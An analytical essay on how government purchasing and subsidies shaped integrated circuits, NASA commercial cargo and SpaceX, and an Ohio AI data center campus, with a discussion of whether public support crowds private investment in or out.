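An integrated circuit combines several transistors and other parts on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild worked out a version suited to mass production the next year. Kilby had no government funding. The armed services were spending heavily on shrinking electronics, including $26 million on an Army program, but none of their programs produced the integrated circuit (Slomovic 1988, *Anteing Up*).

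Government demand for integrated circuits mattered because IBM, the largest private customer for semiconductors, had decided against using them in its System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the computer that would guide Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Both needed small, light electronics that rarely failed, and were willing to pay for them.

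The table shows the sales and average prices that followed. The sales figures come from Slomovic, and the prices from the economist John Tilton's 1971 study of the industry. Dividing sales by price gives the approximate number of circuits sold.

| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share | Average price | Circuits sold (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
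| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 | 0.08 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $31.60 | 0.5 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $18.50 | 2.2 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $8.33 | 9.5 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.05 | 29 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $3.32 | 69 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $2.33 | 134 |

The early shares are estimates. The trade magazine Electronics World (1965) put the military share of 1964 sales at about 65%, perhaps because it counted some sales to government contractors as industrial. Either way, government was the main customer until the mid-1960s.

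Individual orders show the same fall in price. MIT, which designed the Apollo computer, bought 100 Fairchild circuits in February 1962 at $43.50 each and 200 more in April at $29.10, according to EEJournal. MIT had also ordered 64 circuits from Texas Instruments, which made them by hand and charged $1,000 each. It was still waiting for them when Fairchild delivered its first orders within days. Much of the early saving thus came from a better production method, which Fairchild had developed before NASA placed an order.

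Military demand for integrated circuits, spread over many kinds of equipment, mattered more than Apollo's, and Apollo gets more credit than its purchases justify. Fairchild shipped about 100,000 circuits for Apollo in 1964, around 5% of the number sold that year. FedTech (2018) repeats a documentary's much higher figure, that NASA was buying 60% of the country's integrated circuits by the mid-1960s. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the Apollo computer used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, which comes to at most $6 million. Government purchases from 1962 to 1965 totaled $111 million. The museum adds that the Minuteman missile had become the largest single user by 1965.

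The price fell because makers learned as they produced. The average price fell by a little under a quarter each time the total number of circuits ever sold doubled. Government orders sped up this learning, and the agencies also sent makers detailed fault reports and paid some bills before delivery. They usually wanted a second supplier for each circuit, so companies shared designs and more of them learned how to make the chips.

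Competition for private customers then pushed prices down further. Fairchild cut its prices sharply in May 1964, before most private buyers had arrived. "The war is on," said a competitor quoted in Electronics (1964). Spokesmen for two other competitors said Fairchild was dumping circuits that had failed to meet government specifications. If they were right, military orders unintentionally helped civilian buyers by creating a supply of cheap rejects. By late 1965, industrial customers could buy some circuits for a dollar.

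The table suggests that cheap circuits would have come about a year later without the government as a customer. Makers had sold about 2.8 million circuits by the end of 1964, and private buyers alone did not reach that number until about the end of 1965. This rough estimate assumes that learning depended only on the number sold and that private orders would have stayed the same.

But private orders would have been smaller without military orders. Private customers bought only about $1 million of circuits in 1963, when the average price was over $30, and $70 million in 1966, when it was about $5. The price would have stayed high for longer and discouraged the buyers whose orders were needed to lower it, so the delay would probably have been more than a year.

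Fred Kaplan, quoted by FedTech, credits government with creating the demand that made mass production possible. Slomovic considers the argument that government at best produced the industry "a few years earlier", but does not adopt it. She thinks it makes little sense to ask whether the industry would have arisen without government, because better circuits led to new uses, which in turn required better circuits. She judges the military's influence largely positive. Still, computers were becoming too complex to wire together from separate parts, so their makers would eventually have needed integrated circuits even without government demand. A delay of two or three years seems a reasonable guess. That would have been a large effect, since sales grew almost fourfold between 1965 and 1968.

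### NASA's commercial cargo program from 2006

NASA planned to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010 and needed another way to supply the International Space Station. NASA program manager Alan Lindenmoyer said the agency would have loved to order cargo deliveries from a catalog, but no American company offered them (Cohen, 2013, *Interview with Alan Lindenmoyer*). In 2006 NASA set aside $500 million to help companies develop the service.

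The money came with unusual terms, which Hackler (2014) describes in *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services*, NASA's history of the program. NASA and each company agreed on a list of milestones with a fixed payment for each. The company was paid only for the milestones it met and had to cover any overruns itself. SpaceX eventually had 40 milestones, ranging from design reviews and engine tests to flights. Early ones required proof that it had raised private money, so NASA could end the agreement before spending much if SpaceX failed to raise it.

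In return, the companies kept their designs and could sell the same rockets to anyone. NASA also gave up its usual right to cancel a contract whenever it liked, which made its promise more useful to investors. NASA could withdraw only if both sides agreed, if the company failed to perform, or for reasons beyond NASA's control, such as Congress refusing to fund the contract.

| Company | Government money for development | Company's own share | First delivery to the station | Supply contract of December 2008 |
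|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $396 million | $454 million (53%) | May 2012 | $1.6 billion for 12 flights |
| Orbital Sciences | $425 million | $590 million (58%) | September 2013 | $1.9 billion for 8 flights |
| Rocketplane Kistler | $32 million | Unknown | None | None |

Congress's auditor, GAO, found that 95% of the $290.1 million spent by the end of the 2008 fiscal year had gone to the companies as milestone payments. SpaceX ran about two and a half years late, and in 2011 Congress provided extra money. Although the price was meant to be fixed, NASA added $118 million to SpaceX's original $278 million, for tests and other work meant to reduce the risk of failure. By then the Shuttle was about to retire, and NASA told Congress that it depended on the companies. Without an alternative, NASA couldn't easily hold them to the original price.

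The supply contracts were separate from the development money and much larger. SpaceX won its contract before the Falcon 9 rocket had flown. Its smaller Falcon 1 had reached orbit only that September, after three failures. The contract paid $133 million a flight, which gave SpaceX years of expected income while it was still short of cash.

By June 2017, NASA had paid about $89,000 per kilogram delivered by SpaceX and $135,000 per kilogram delivered by Orbital, including failed flights, while the Shuttle would have cost about $272,000, according to Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*. Prices did not keep falling as they had for circuits. SpaceX's average price per kilogram rose by about half in NASA's next round of contracts, which was worth up to $14 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. But the service has lasted, and companies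 had flown 55 supply missions by early 2026, according to the Commercial Space Federation (2026).

### The estimates for Falcon 9

Supporters of commercial contracting often point to the cost of developing Falcon 9. SpaceX spent about $300 million on it, plus $90 million on Falcon 1, which shared some technology, and NASA verified both figures. Using a standard cost model, NASA at first estimated that developing Falcon 9 by its traditional methods would have cost $3.977 billion, about ten times SpaceX's total for the two rockets.

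The tenfold saving was an overestimate. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives revised figures, which staff calculated after visiting SpaceX. They had originally counted some weights in the wrong category and had not known how much existing hardware SpaceX was reusing. The revised estimate was $1,383 million for a traditional contract that repays the company's costs and adds a fee, and $443 million for a fixed-price contract. SpaceX's actual cost was close to the fixed-price figure.

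The revised estimates still suggest a saving of about two-thirds, but the estimate for a traditional contract includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, program support and a reserve for unexpected costs, all of which the fixed-price estimate leaves out. Those items account for about half of the difference. The rest comes from assumptions such as stable requirements, less oversight and leaner management. NASA did not study in detail why SpaceX's costs were so low. Commercial contracting probably cut costs substantially, but by a factor closer to three than ten.

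### Rocketplane Kistler and the missing order

Rocketplane Kistler looked strong on engineering. Its predecessor had finished about three-quarters of the hardware for a reusable rocket by 2004, and veterans of Apollo and the Shuttle ran the project. But the company's finances were weak, and its predecessor had gone bankrupt in 2003 with debts of over $600 million.

NASA offered the company up to $207 million in 2006, on condition that it raised the rest of the money it needed. By July 2007 the company had raised $300 million of the required $500 million. NASA ended the agreement that October, after paying $32 million.

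Rocketplane Kistler blamed investors' refusal to fund it on the lack of a guaranteed order. NASA had told investors that joining the program did not guarantee a supply contract, and in the summer of 2007 it indicated that it might commit to only three flights. NASA had also just extended a contract for Russia to carry crew and cargo. It awarded supply contracts for 20 flights 14 months after Rocketplane Kistler lost its place in the program. An earlier promise might have saved the company, since a lender could have counted on the expected income to repay the debt. But investors had other reasons to refuse, including the mortgage crisis that began that summer and the company's history.

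NASA replaced Rocketplane Kistler with Orbital Sciences, which already had the cash to finish its rocket. NASA had learned to weigh a company's finances as heavily as its engineering. Choosing companies this way made failure less likely, but it also favored those that needed less public help.

### Whether the rockets would have come anyway

NASA was the only customer for American cargo deliveries to the International Space Station. Without NASA's demand, SpaceX's Dragon capsule would almost certainly not have appeared when it did. The station would have relied on Russian, European and Japanese spacecraft, and would probably have received less cargo.

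By 2011 the US government was the only customer for American rocket launches, while satellite companies around the world bought theirs elsewhere. SpaceX was already working on its Falcon rockets and an early version of its Dragon capsule when NASA announced its cargo program. It had planned to build a five-engine rocket next, but chose nine engines to meet NASA's cargo needs. NASA dominated SpaceX's early business. The first five Falcon 9 flights, from June 2010 to March 2013, all carried a Dragon or a mock-up of one.

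SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told Hackler that without NASA the company would probably be "limping instead of running". Elon Musk said SpaceX could not have started without NASA, though he had founded it four years before the program began. Both had reason to flatter an important customer, but the finances support Shotwell's view. NASA paid nearly half the development costs and placed a $1.6 billion order when the company was struggling. Without that support, Falcon 9 would probably have come several years later, and SpaceX might well have failed before then.

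A first customer can get a rocket built but can't ensure that others will want to use it. NASA's money got both Falcon 9 and Orbital's Antares built, under a program meant to create rockets that private companies would also use. Satellite companies bought many Falcon 9 launches from late 2013 onward, but Antares has flown almost entirely for NASA.

### What carries over to AI data centers

All three purchases met the government's own needs. The agencies knew what they wanted the product to do, accepted the risk that it would fail, and paid enough to make suppliers invest. The suppliers could later use the same skills or products to serve private customers. Above all, government made up most of the early market, when private buyers were few or doubtful.

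AI data centers meet some of these conditions. Like rockets, they need a lot of money before they earn any. Some developers are short of cash, and the military needs secure computing. Chips get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, and a company that builds for the government can apply what it learns to other projects.

But the government is far from the largest customer. US investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking is more than $400 billion a year, or 1.4% of gross domestic product. To match its 72% share of the circuit market in 1965, the government would have to spend about $300 billion a year. The $46 billion the Pentagon has requested for AI infrastructure would be about a tenth of one year's investment.

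A small buyer also adds little to learning. In the 1960s, the price of integrated circuits fell by a little under a quarter with each doubling of total output. If AI hardware followed the same pattern, a government order that raised total output by 10% would lower the price by only about 4%. In 1963, when government bought 94% of all integrated circuits, its orders accounted for nearly all the learning. Unlike with integrated circuits, no one needs to persuade private companies that AI computing is useful.

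The precedents apply better to products that data centers could use but private buyers still hesitate to order, such as new types of nuclear reactor. A government could be the main early customer for these products, and its orders could lower the price for later buyers. Rocketplane Kistler's failure suggests that the government should commit to buying before developers seek private funding. If it offers only development money and decides on orders later, the companies that most need its help may be out of business by then.

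## The Portsmouth campus in Ohio, where several kinds of support meet

SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy plans to build a data center campus called PORTS-Pike in southern Ohio, at and beside the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium from the 1950s until 2001. Six months before the data center had a tenant, the federal government announced the money for a giant power plant to supply it.

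The campus would have 10 GW of facility power, about half the total for the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers. Building and equipping it would take around $300 billion at Epoch AI's typical cost. The federal promises in the table come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) and a fact sheet that the Department of Energy (2026) published the same day, March 20.

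| Part | Who supplies it | Promise in March 2026 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Energy Department and SB Energy | Lease of federal land, with SB Energy paying for faster cleanup | Most buildings planned for private land |
| Gas power | Japan pays, a SoftBank affiliate develops | 9.2 GW for $33.3 billion | About 2 GW seeking permits |
| Transmission | AEP Ohio builds, SB Energy pays | $4.2 billion of lines and substations | Preferred route chosen, state approval still needed |
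| Data center | SB Energy | 10 GW of facility power | Waiting for a federal wetlands permit |
| Tenant | OpenAI | None named | 20-year lease of about 8 GW of IT power |
| Credit support | Nvidia | None | Guarantee of up to $105 billion |
| Local tax terms | Pike County | None | Non-binding terms approved in November |

### Who owns the land

Most of the campus would be on private land, although the Energy Department presented it as a redevelopment of federal land and Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) also places it there. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, the company's request for help with federal permits, puts the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reports that SB Energy told investors in its filing to sell shares to the public that a substantial majority of the 17 buildings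 would not be on Energy Department property. That filing is the strongest evidence, since investors can sue over false statements in it.

The other descriptions are easy to reconcile. OpenAI (2026) describes a campus on both private land and cleaned-up federal land. The government's permit website gives a smaller area of 1,300 private acres because it covers only the two buildings now under review. The gas plant would occupy another 770 acres just south of the federal site, according to Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country’s Largest Gas Power Plant*.

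The federal site still offers some advantages. OpenAI expects to use the site's water system, and the government gets a private company to pay for some of the cleanup.

### Japan's money for the gas plant

In July 2025 Japan agreed to provide $550 billion for projects in the United States in return for lower tariffs on its exports. The Ohio gas plant was in the first group of projects, which the Commerce Department announced on February 17, 2026, according to POWER.

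Under the agreement, a committee headed by the Commerce Secretary recommends a project and the president decides whether to approve it. Japan then has at least 45 business days to provide the money. It can refuse, but the president may then raise tariffs again. The money goes into a special purpose vehicle, a US-controlled company that exists only for that project.

The two countries split the project's profits evenly until Japan has received an agreed amount, and the United States then takes 90%. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis consider this closer to a loan than to Japanese ownership, according to Inside Climate News' *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*. If the plant earned $4 billion a year after running costs, Japan would need almost 17 years to recover $33.3 billion, even without interest. The United States would collect the same amount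 over that period without investing anything.

Latitude Media reports that the US government will own the plant. The plant would therefore be much closer to a state-run project than the data center, which SB Energy will own. Control of the vehicle could give Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a say in who buys the electricity, and therefore in which AI company can use most of the campus. OpenAI did not mention any such decision when it announced its lease.

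It is unclear how much of the Japanese money has arrived. An Energy Department spokesperson told Inside Climate News in the spring that the government had the first portion. But SB Energy told investors in September that the gas plants still had no financing or construction contracts. Both statements could be true if the first payment covers only early development.

### OpenAI's lease and Nvidia's guarantee

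OpenAI's lease covers about 8 GW of IT power in buildings that SB Energy will build, own and operate. OpenAI starts paying for each part only when it is ready to use. SB Energy expects $430 billion of revenue from its data center contracts, which also cover 1.59 GW in Texas, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). If all the contracts last 20 years and pay the same rate per gigawatt, OpenAI would owe about $18 billion a year for the finished Ohio campus, excluding chips.

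Lenders would hesitate to rely on that income alone, because OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*. The administration had ruled out a federal backstop, so Nvidia provided a private one. In its quarterly report to regulators, Nvidia (2026) sets out the main terms:

- The guarantee covers leases for about 4.25 GW of IT power, in nine phases, and Nvidia can choose to support about 3.8 GW more.
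- Each phase's guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins. The first should begin in the year to January 2029.
- Certain defaults by the tenant trigger payment. Nvidia covers only defined parts of the rent and power bills, up to $105 billion in total, and expects the amount to fall over each 20-year lease.
- The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.
- In return, the site will use Nvidia's AI hardware exclusively, with limited exceptions.

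A separate Nvidia filing from August 17 gives more detail on the triggers, which include OpenAI becoming insolvent and defaulting on the lease, or failing to pay required rent, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026). Nvidia would then generally pay the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever the owner recovers from a new tenant or a sale. For example, if the guaranteed value of one building were $10 billion and a new lease were worth $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion. OpenAI would have to repay that amount, but Nvidia's claim would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

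Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to take this risk. Its *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of hardware at the 4.25 GW site would bring in $150 to $200 billion in revenue. Nvidia rejects the criticism that the arrangement is circular, arguing that OpenAI will pay the rent and that other tenants could use the site if OpenAI left. But OpenAI would be most likely to default after a collapse in demand for AI, when other tenants would be scarce.

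The guarantee does little to protect lenders while a building is under construction. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said in November that it applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computers are under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026). If the project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing. When Nvidia announced the guarantee, SB Energy still had to arrange the project's debt and equity (Rooprai and Bautzer, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, 2026).

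### Progress by late 2026

Officials held a ceremonial groundbreaking in March, and SB Energy planned to start building the data center that summer. In September the company told investors that construction had not begun. State records from September and October include plans for six data center buildings, a 1.77 GW gas plant and a 33-mile pipeline. Salley found that Ohio had approved one construction stormwater permit, but found no proof of full-scale building work.

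The first buildings need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers because the work would affect wetlands. SB Energy applied on May 27, shortly before the project joined the FAST-41 program. In July, Ohio's environmental agency found a related water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information about wetlands, endangered species and alternatives.

The original federal target was late December. On September 28 the Permitting Council's director granted the Corps' request for more time, and the Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) now estimates completion on January 29, 2027. Two of the four federal processes are complete. A one-month delay is minor for a project of this size, but it shows that presidential backing and FAST-41 have not made the permit quick or certain.

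SB Energy and OpenAI still expect the first 0.8 GW in 2028. This phase can rely largely on AEP's existing lines, so it doesn't have to wait for the new gas plant or the planned 50-mile transmission line. If construction starts in early 2027, SB Energy would have less than two years to finish, which is within Epoch AI's range for large sites but leaves little room for further delay.

The rest of the campus needs new power plants and transmission. The first phase of the gas plant would supply about 2 GW. Construction is due to start in early 2027, and operation in the third quarter of 2028. Both the plant and the transmission line need approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board. OpenAI expects construction of the whole campus to continue until 2032. The most realistic expectation for 2028 is therefore 0.8 GW, or 8% of the headline figure.

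### Pike County's tax terms

On November 18, Pike County's commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet with SB Energy. Salley (2026) reported in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* that they had received the full document only that day, after negotiators finished it at 1:30 in the morning. The county's lawyer said SB Energy would pay nothing until the two sides signed a final agreement.

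The main offer would fully exempt each building from tax for 15 years. In exchange, the company would pay local governments and schools $1.5 billion if it builds all 17 buildings, according to Pike County's term sheet (2026). It would pay $120 million of that in installments between signing and September 2029, whether or not any building is running. The rest would come from annual payments of about $5.4 million for each operating building.

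That is probably far less than ordinary property tax would raise. Each building would have about 470 MW of IT power and, by Epoch AI's estimate, cost around $6.6 billion without computers. If half of that cost were taxed as real estate at 1%, the tax on one building would be $33 million a year, about six times the annual payment. But an empty site would bring in almost no tax, so the county still gains if the exemption is needed to attract the campus.

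Other payments are less certain. SB Energy would pay $300 million in three installments as it financed the first, third and fifth buildings, but only if a new port authority exempted construction materials from sales tax. The county also wants guaranteed sales tax payments of $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion over 15 years, in case the company wins a state exemption. The conditions depend on SB Energy's talks with Ohio.

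Local opposition has been unusually weak. More than 100 residents attended an open house about the gas plant in July, and Inside Climate News found no sign of an organized campaign. Gina Doyle, one of the few outspoken opponents, attributed the weak opposition to the area's long dependence on the uranium plant for jobs. Local opposition has stopped many projects elsewhere, so its weakness here may help SB Energy as much as any federal support.

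### Doubts about power and money

Energy analysts have raised four main concerns about the gas plant.

The plant would cost almost $3,600 per kilowatt, two to three times what a combined-cycle plant cost two years earlier. Ric O'Connell of GridLab, a nonprofit that advises on electricity, expects its backers to shrink or cancel the plant once Trump leaves office.

Turbines are scarce, and Timothy Fox of the research firm ClearView Energy Partners wanted more detail on which models the plant would use. SB Energy replied that SoftBank had reserved enough from GE Vernova and other suppliers. At the July open house, SB Energy said the plant would use three models, from small turbines similar to jet engines to large combined-cycle units. The smaller turbines may provide some power sooner, but they burn more gas per unit of electricity.

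Fox calculated that the full 9.2 GW plant would burn 1.2 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day if it ran 90% of the time. That is about a fifth of what Ohio produced in 2024. The planned pipeline could deliver some of this gas, but the plant also needs contracts with producers.

The plant needs PJM's approval to connect to the grid, which could take years. Susan Tierney of the consulting firm Analysis Group found it hard to imagine the project being finished by January 2029.

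The Energy Department called the project "shovel-ready" and said the administration was committed to completing it, but did not directly address any of the four concerns. The developers have since applied for permits for a plant of about 2 GW, which makes the plan more believable, but the other 7 GW or so remains doubtful.

The project's finances are also fragile. SB Energy lost $3.2 billion on revenue of $139 million in the first half of 2026, and its filing showed no data center in operation. The company had hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion by selling shares, but may wait until December or 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. If Nvidia declines to support the second half of the campus, OpenAI must find another guarantor. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh told Inside Climate News that the companies are "basically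 all bankrolling each other", so trouble at one could quickly spread to the others.

### Which steps needed government

AEP's chief executive, Bill Fehrman, overstated the case when he said the investment would not be possible without the partnership between the administration, SoftBank and AEP. SB Energy could have bought private land and leased buildings to OpenAI without federal help. Nvidia had its own reasons to offer a guarantee, and the developer is paying for the transmission lines.

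The first 0.8 GW needs little from government except permits, which only remove an obstacle that government controls. The Energy Department and SoftBank's role in the trade deal probably helped bring the project to Pike County, but SB Energy might otherwise have built a similar first phase elsewhere.

The gas plant depends far more on government. Private developers build large gas plants for data centers, so SB Energy or its partners might have financed the first 2 GW themselves. Raising $33.3 billion would have been much harder for such an expensive plant that relies on one main customer without a strong credit rating. Japan provided that money only because the US government demanded it in a trade negotiation. Government support could therefore add a lot of computing after 2028, but only if the later phases of the gas plant are built.

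## Whether public support adds private investment or displaces it

Economists say that public support crowds in private investment when it leads companies to spend more of their own money, and crowds it out when it leads the recipient or another company to spend less. Japan's money for the Portsmouth gas plant may fund a project that no private lender would have financed, while a tax break for Google's servers may subsidize purchases the company had already decided to make.

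Suppose the government gives $3 billion toward the hypothetical $30 billion campus. If the company would not have built it otherwise, the grant brings in $27 billion of private money. If the company would have built it anyway, its own spending falls by $3 billion. Where p is the chance that the grant changes the decision, the expected change in private spending, in billions of dollars, is

27p − 3(1 − p) = 30p − 3.

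The grant increases private investment on average only if it changes the company's decision more than 10% of the time. Bartik found that ordinary business incentives do so 2% to 25% of the time. At those rates, the average effect ranges from a $2.4 billion decrease in private investment to a $4.5 billion increase. His figures mostly concern where companies build, so the chance that a grant adds a campus to the country is probably lower. But a company might invest the $3 billion it saved in another campus.

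### How support can work in either direction

Public support can add private investment by sharing risk. Lenders who can't tell sound borrowers from weak ones may refuse both, because raising the interest rate drives away the sound ones first. A public guarantee can then help sound projects get loans.

Public money can also pay for something that many companies need but none will buy alone. If a $600 million transmission line were worth $300 million to each of three developers, their combined benefit would be $900 million, but none would pay for it unless the others contributed.

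An early government order can prove that a product works and has buyers, as NASA's cargo program did for SpaceX, though AI computing no longer needs that proof.

The simplest form of crowding out is paying for what companies had already planned. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) measures this for renewable energy by comparing counties that qualified for extra clean energy tax credits under a 2022 law with other counties that have many fossil fuel jobs. Capacity grew by about 82 MW more in the qualifying counties. After removing projects that developers had planned before the law passed, the gain was 27 MW, about a third as much. Even that may overstate the national effect, since some developers could have moved projects from one county to another.

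Support can also displace investment by companies that receive none of it. If a subsidized developer buys more turbines, others may have to wait longer for theirs. Heavy government borrowing can raise interest rates and lead a homebuilder or factory owner to drop a project. Chodorow-Reich (2025) counts this among the costs of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. One $30 billion campus is about 0.1% of US gross domestic product, too little to move interest rates noticeably, but a program for ten or twenty campuses might be enough to do so.

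A government can also back the wrong company. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) describes fears of favoritism after the government took its stake in Intel. The stake gave the government a financial reason to prefer Intel over its competitors. The deal also released Intel from the construction milestones attached to its main award, which were the government's best means of ensuring that the money paid for new factories.

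### When a subsidy buys equipment and when it raises prices

Whether a subsidy adds equipment depends largely on how easily manufacturers can make more. Economists call supply elastic if a small price increase brings much more output, and inelastic if it brings only a little more.

Suppose manufacturers sell 100 turbines a year at $100 million each, and buyers want one fewer for every $1 million added to the price. The government then pays buyers $20 million for each turbine they buy. If supply is elastic, manufacturers make four more turbines for every $1 million increase in price, and if it is inelastic, they make one more for every $4 million increase.

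| | Elastic supply | Inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|
| Price the manufacturer receives | $104 million | $116 million |
| Price the buyer pays after the subsidy | $84 million | $96 million |
| Turbines sold | 116 | 104 |
| Cost to the government | $2.32 billion | $2.08 billion |
| Cost to the government per extra turbine | $145 million | $520 million |

The subsidy is the same in both cases, but inelastic supply sends four-fifths of its value to manufacturers through higher prices.

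If manufacturers can't make any more turbines, a subsidy can still appear to increase purchases. Suppose only half the buyers qualify. The price rises to $110 million, the subsidized buyers get 55 turbines instead of 50, and the others get 45. A study comparing the two groups would find that the subsidized group bought ten more turbines, even though the total hadn't changed. Studies that compare favored counties or firms with others can likewise count displaced investment as new investment.

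### Goolsbee's evidence on equipment prices

*Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (Goolsbee, 1997; journal version 1998) provides the best-known evidence that tax incentives raise prices. Goolsbee used past changes in US investment incentives and found that a 10% investment tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5% to 7%, so manufacturers captured roughly a third to two-thirds of the credit. The effect lasted several years, and the manufacturers' workers also earned higher wages.

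Later economists have challenged Goolsbee's finding. Whelan (1999), at the Federal Reserve, argued that the incentives happened to coincide with changes in manufacturers' costs, and found no link between incentives and prices after accounting for those costs. House, Mocanu and Shapiro (2017), in *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives*, reproduced Goolsbee's finding with the original data, but found it weaker with revised figures and more years of data. They estimated that an incentive worth 1% of the price raises purchases by about 2%, but domestic production by only about 1%, since imports supply much of the rest.

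At that rate, the federal write-off's lasting gain of 2.6% on servers would raise server purchases by about 5%. A chip made in Taiwan adds as much computing to a Texas data center as one made in Arizona, so imported chips are no drawback here. But the estimate is an average over decades and many kinds of equipment, most of which manufacturers could supply fairly quickly.

The later studies are probably right about equipment in general, but Goolsbee's more detailed findings may be a better guide to today's power equipment. He found that prices rose most for equipment with long order backlogs, little competition from imports, and many buyers who could use the incentive. Large gas turbines clearly meet the first condition.

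### Shortages of turbines, transformers and memory chips

Turbine makers have so far behaved much like inelastic suppliers, with higher prices and waits of up to seven years. A subsidy for buying turbines would do little to shorten the queue for the next few years, and could even lengthen it by encouraging more developers to join.

Buyers also face long waits for transformers and switchgear. The grants and loans that OpenAI requested for manufacturers of this equipment would be a better use of public money than helping developers buy it. New factories would help supply respond to demand, while subsidizing purchases would add competition for the same output. The benefit depends on whether manufacturers believe demand will last and how soon new production lines can open.

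The supply of memory chips can be slow to increase even with public money. About 20% of CHIPS Act award funding went to factories for advanced memory, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Micron, the largest American memory maker, postponed the opening of its first New York factory from 2028 to late 2030. Money paid to memory buyers before then would mostly raise prices or move chips from phones and ordinary computers to AI servers. Moving chips could add to AI computing, but would leave fewer for other users.

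### Research spending, grants and guarantees

Some public spending brings in private money. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (2019), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. They studied industries across rich countries and individual French firms. Governments might give more money to industries that are already growing, which would make the funding look more effective than it is, so the economists used changes in defense research budgets, which depend more on military needs than on an industry's prospects.

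That percentage doesn't apply to data centers. If federal agencies spent $1 billion a year on AI computing and raised this by 10%, or $100 million, a 5% rise in private investment would add more than $20 billion, or $200 for every public dollar, which is unrealistic. Research also produces knowledge that companies can build on with their own money, whereas they learn little from another data center full of standard chips.

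Grants to small companies make the effect easier to isolate, because some applicants only just miss the cutoff. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared companies that narrowly won Energy Department research grants with those that narrowly lost. An early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital, from 10% to 19% in a 2014 draft titled *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*. The grants seem to have helped by paying for prototypes, and they worked best for companies that were short of money.

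*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) found that a first grant of up to $150,000 led to 19% more employees and 15% more revenue, while a second grant of up to $1 million had no clear effect on either. The evidence on second grants is weaker because too few companies applied to compare near-winners with near-losers. Each award a company had already won reduced the next award's effect on its patents by about 20%. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of this research, Howell writes that awards to larger, repeat winners seem to displace private investment.

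An older study of the same kind of grant, published by Wallsten in 2000, found instead that the grants displaced companies' own research spending, according to slides from the National Academies. Wallsten had data on 367 winners and only 90 rejected applicants. Howell compared applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, which is a fairer comparison, so her results deserve more weight, at least for young companies.

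The repeat winners in Howell's work are the closest match to firms that invest tens of billions of dollars a year, but they are tiny by comparison. Her research on tax credits for people who invest in startups may be more relevant. The credits increased the number of these investments by about 18% but did not appear to produce more high-tech companies or jobs. One investor explained, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." An AI company that expects enormous profits from building first has the same reason to ignore a small saving on servers.

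The evidence for loan guarantees is strongest for weak borrowers. *Loan Guarantees and Credit Supply* (Bachas, Kim and Yannelis, 2019) examined a federal program that covers up to 85% of a small business loan of $150,000 or less, but 75% of a larger one. An unusually large number of loans were just below the $150,000 limit. This cluster disappeared in 2009 and 2010, when the government temporarily covered 90% of loans of either size, so the difference in coverage almost certainly caused it.

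To a bank, the guarantee is worth the share of losses it covers times the chance of a loss, minus the fee. If the chance of a total loss is 10%, raising the covered share from 75% to 85% is worth 1% of the loan. Bachas and colleagues estimated that an extra subsidy of this size would increase lending by about $19,000 per loan, which is a large response because 1% of a $150,000 loan is only $1,500. They directly observed banks keeping loans under the limit, then used a model to infer how much more banks would lend if the guarantee became more generous.

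The program also has two features that data center loans lack. Borrowers must show that they can't get reasonable credit elsewhere, which rules out a company like Microsoft. And a cap on interest rates applies to about 85% of the loans, which limits how much more banks can charge risky borrowers. Data center lenders can charge more for risk, as they did for the part of Anthropic's chip financing that Broadcom did not guarantee. A federal guarantee of data center loans would probably lower the interest rate more than it increased the amount of lending.

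### The CHIPS Act

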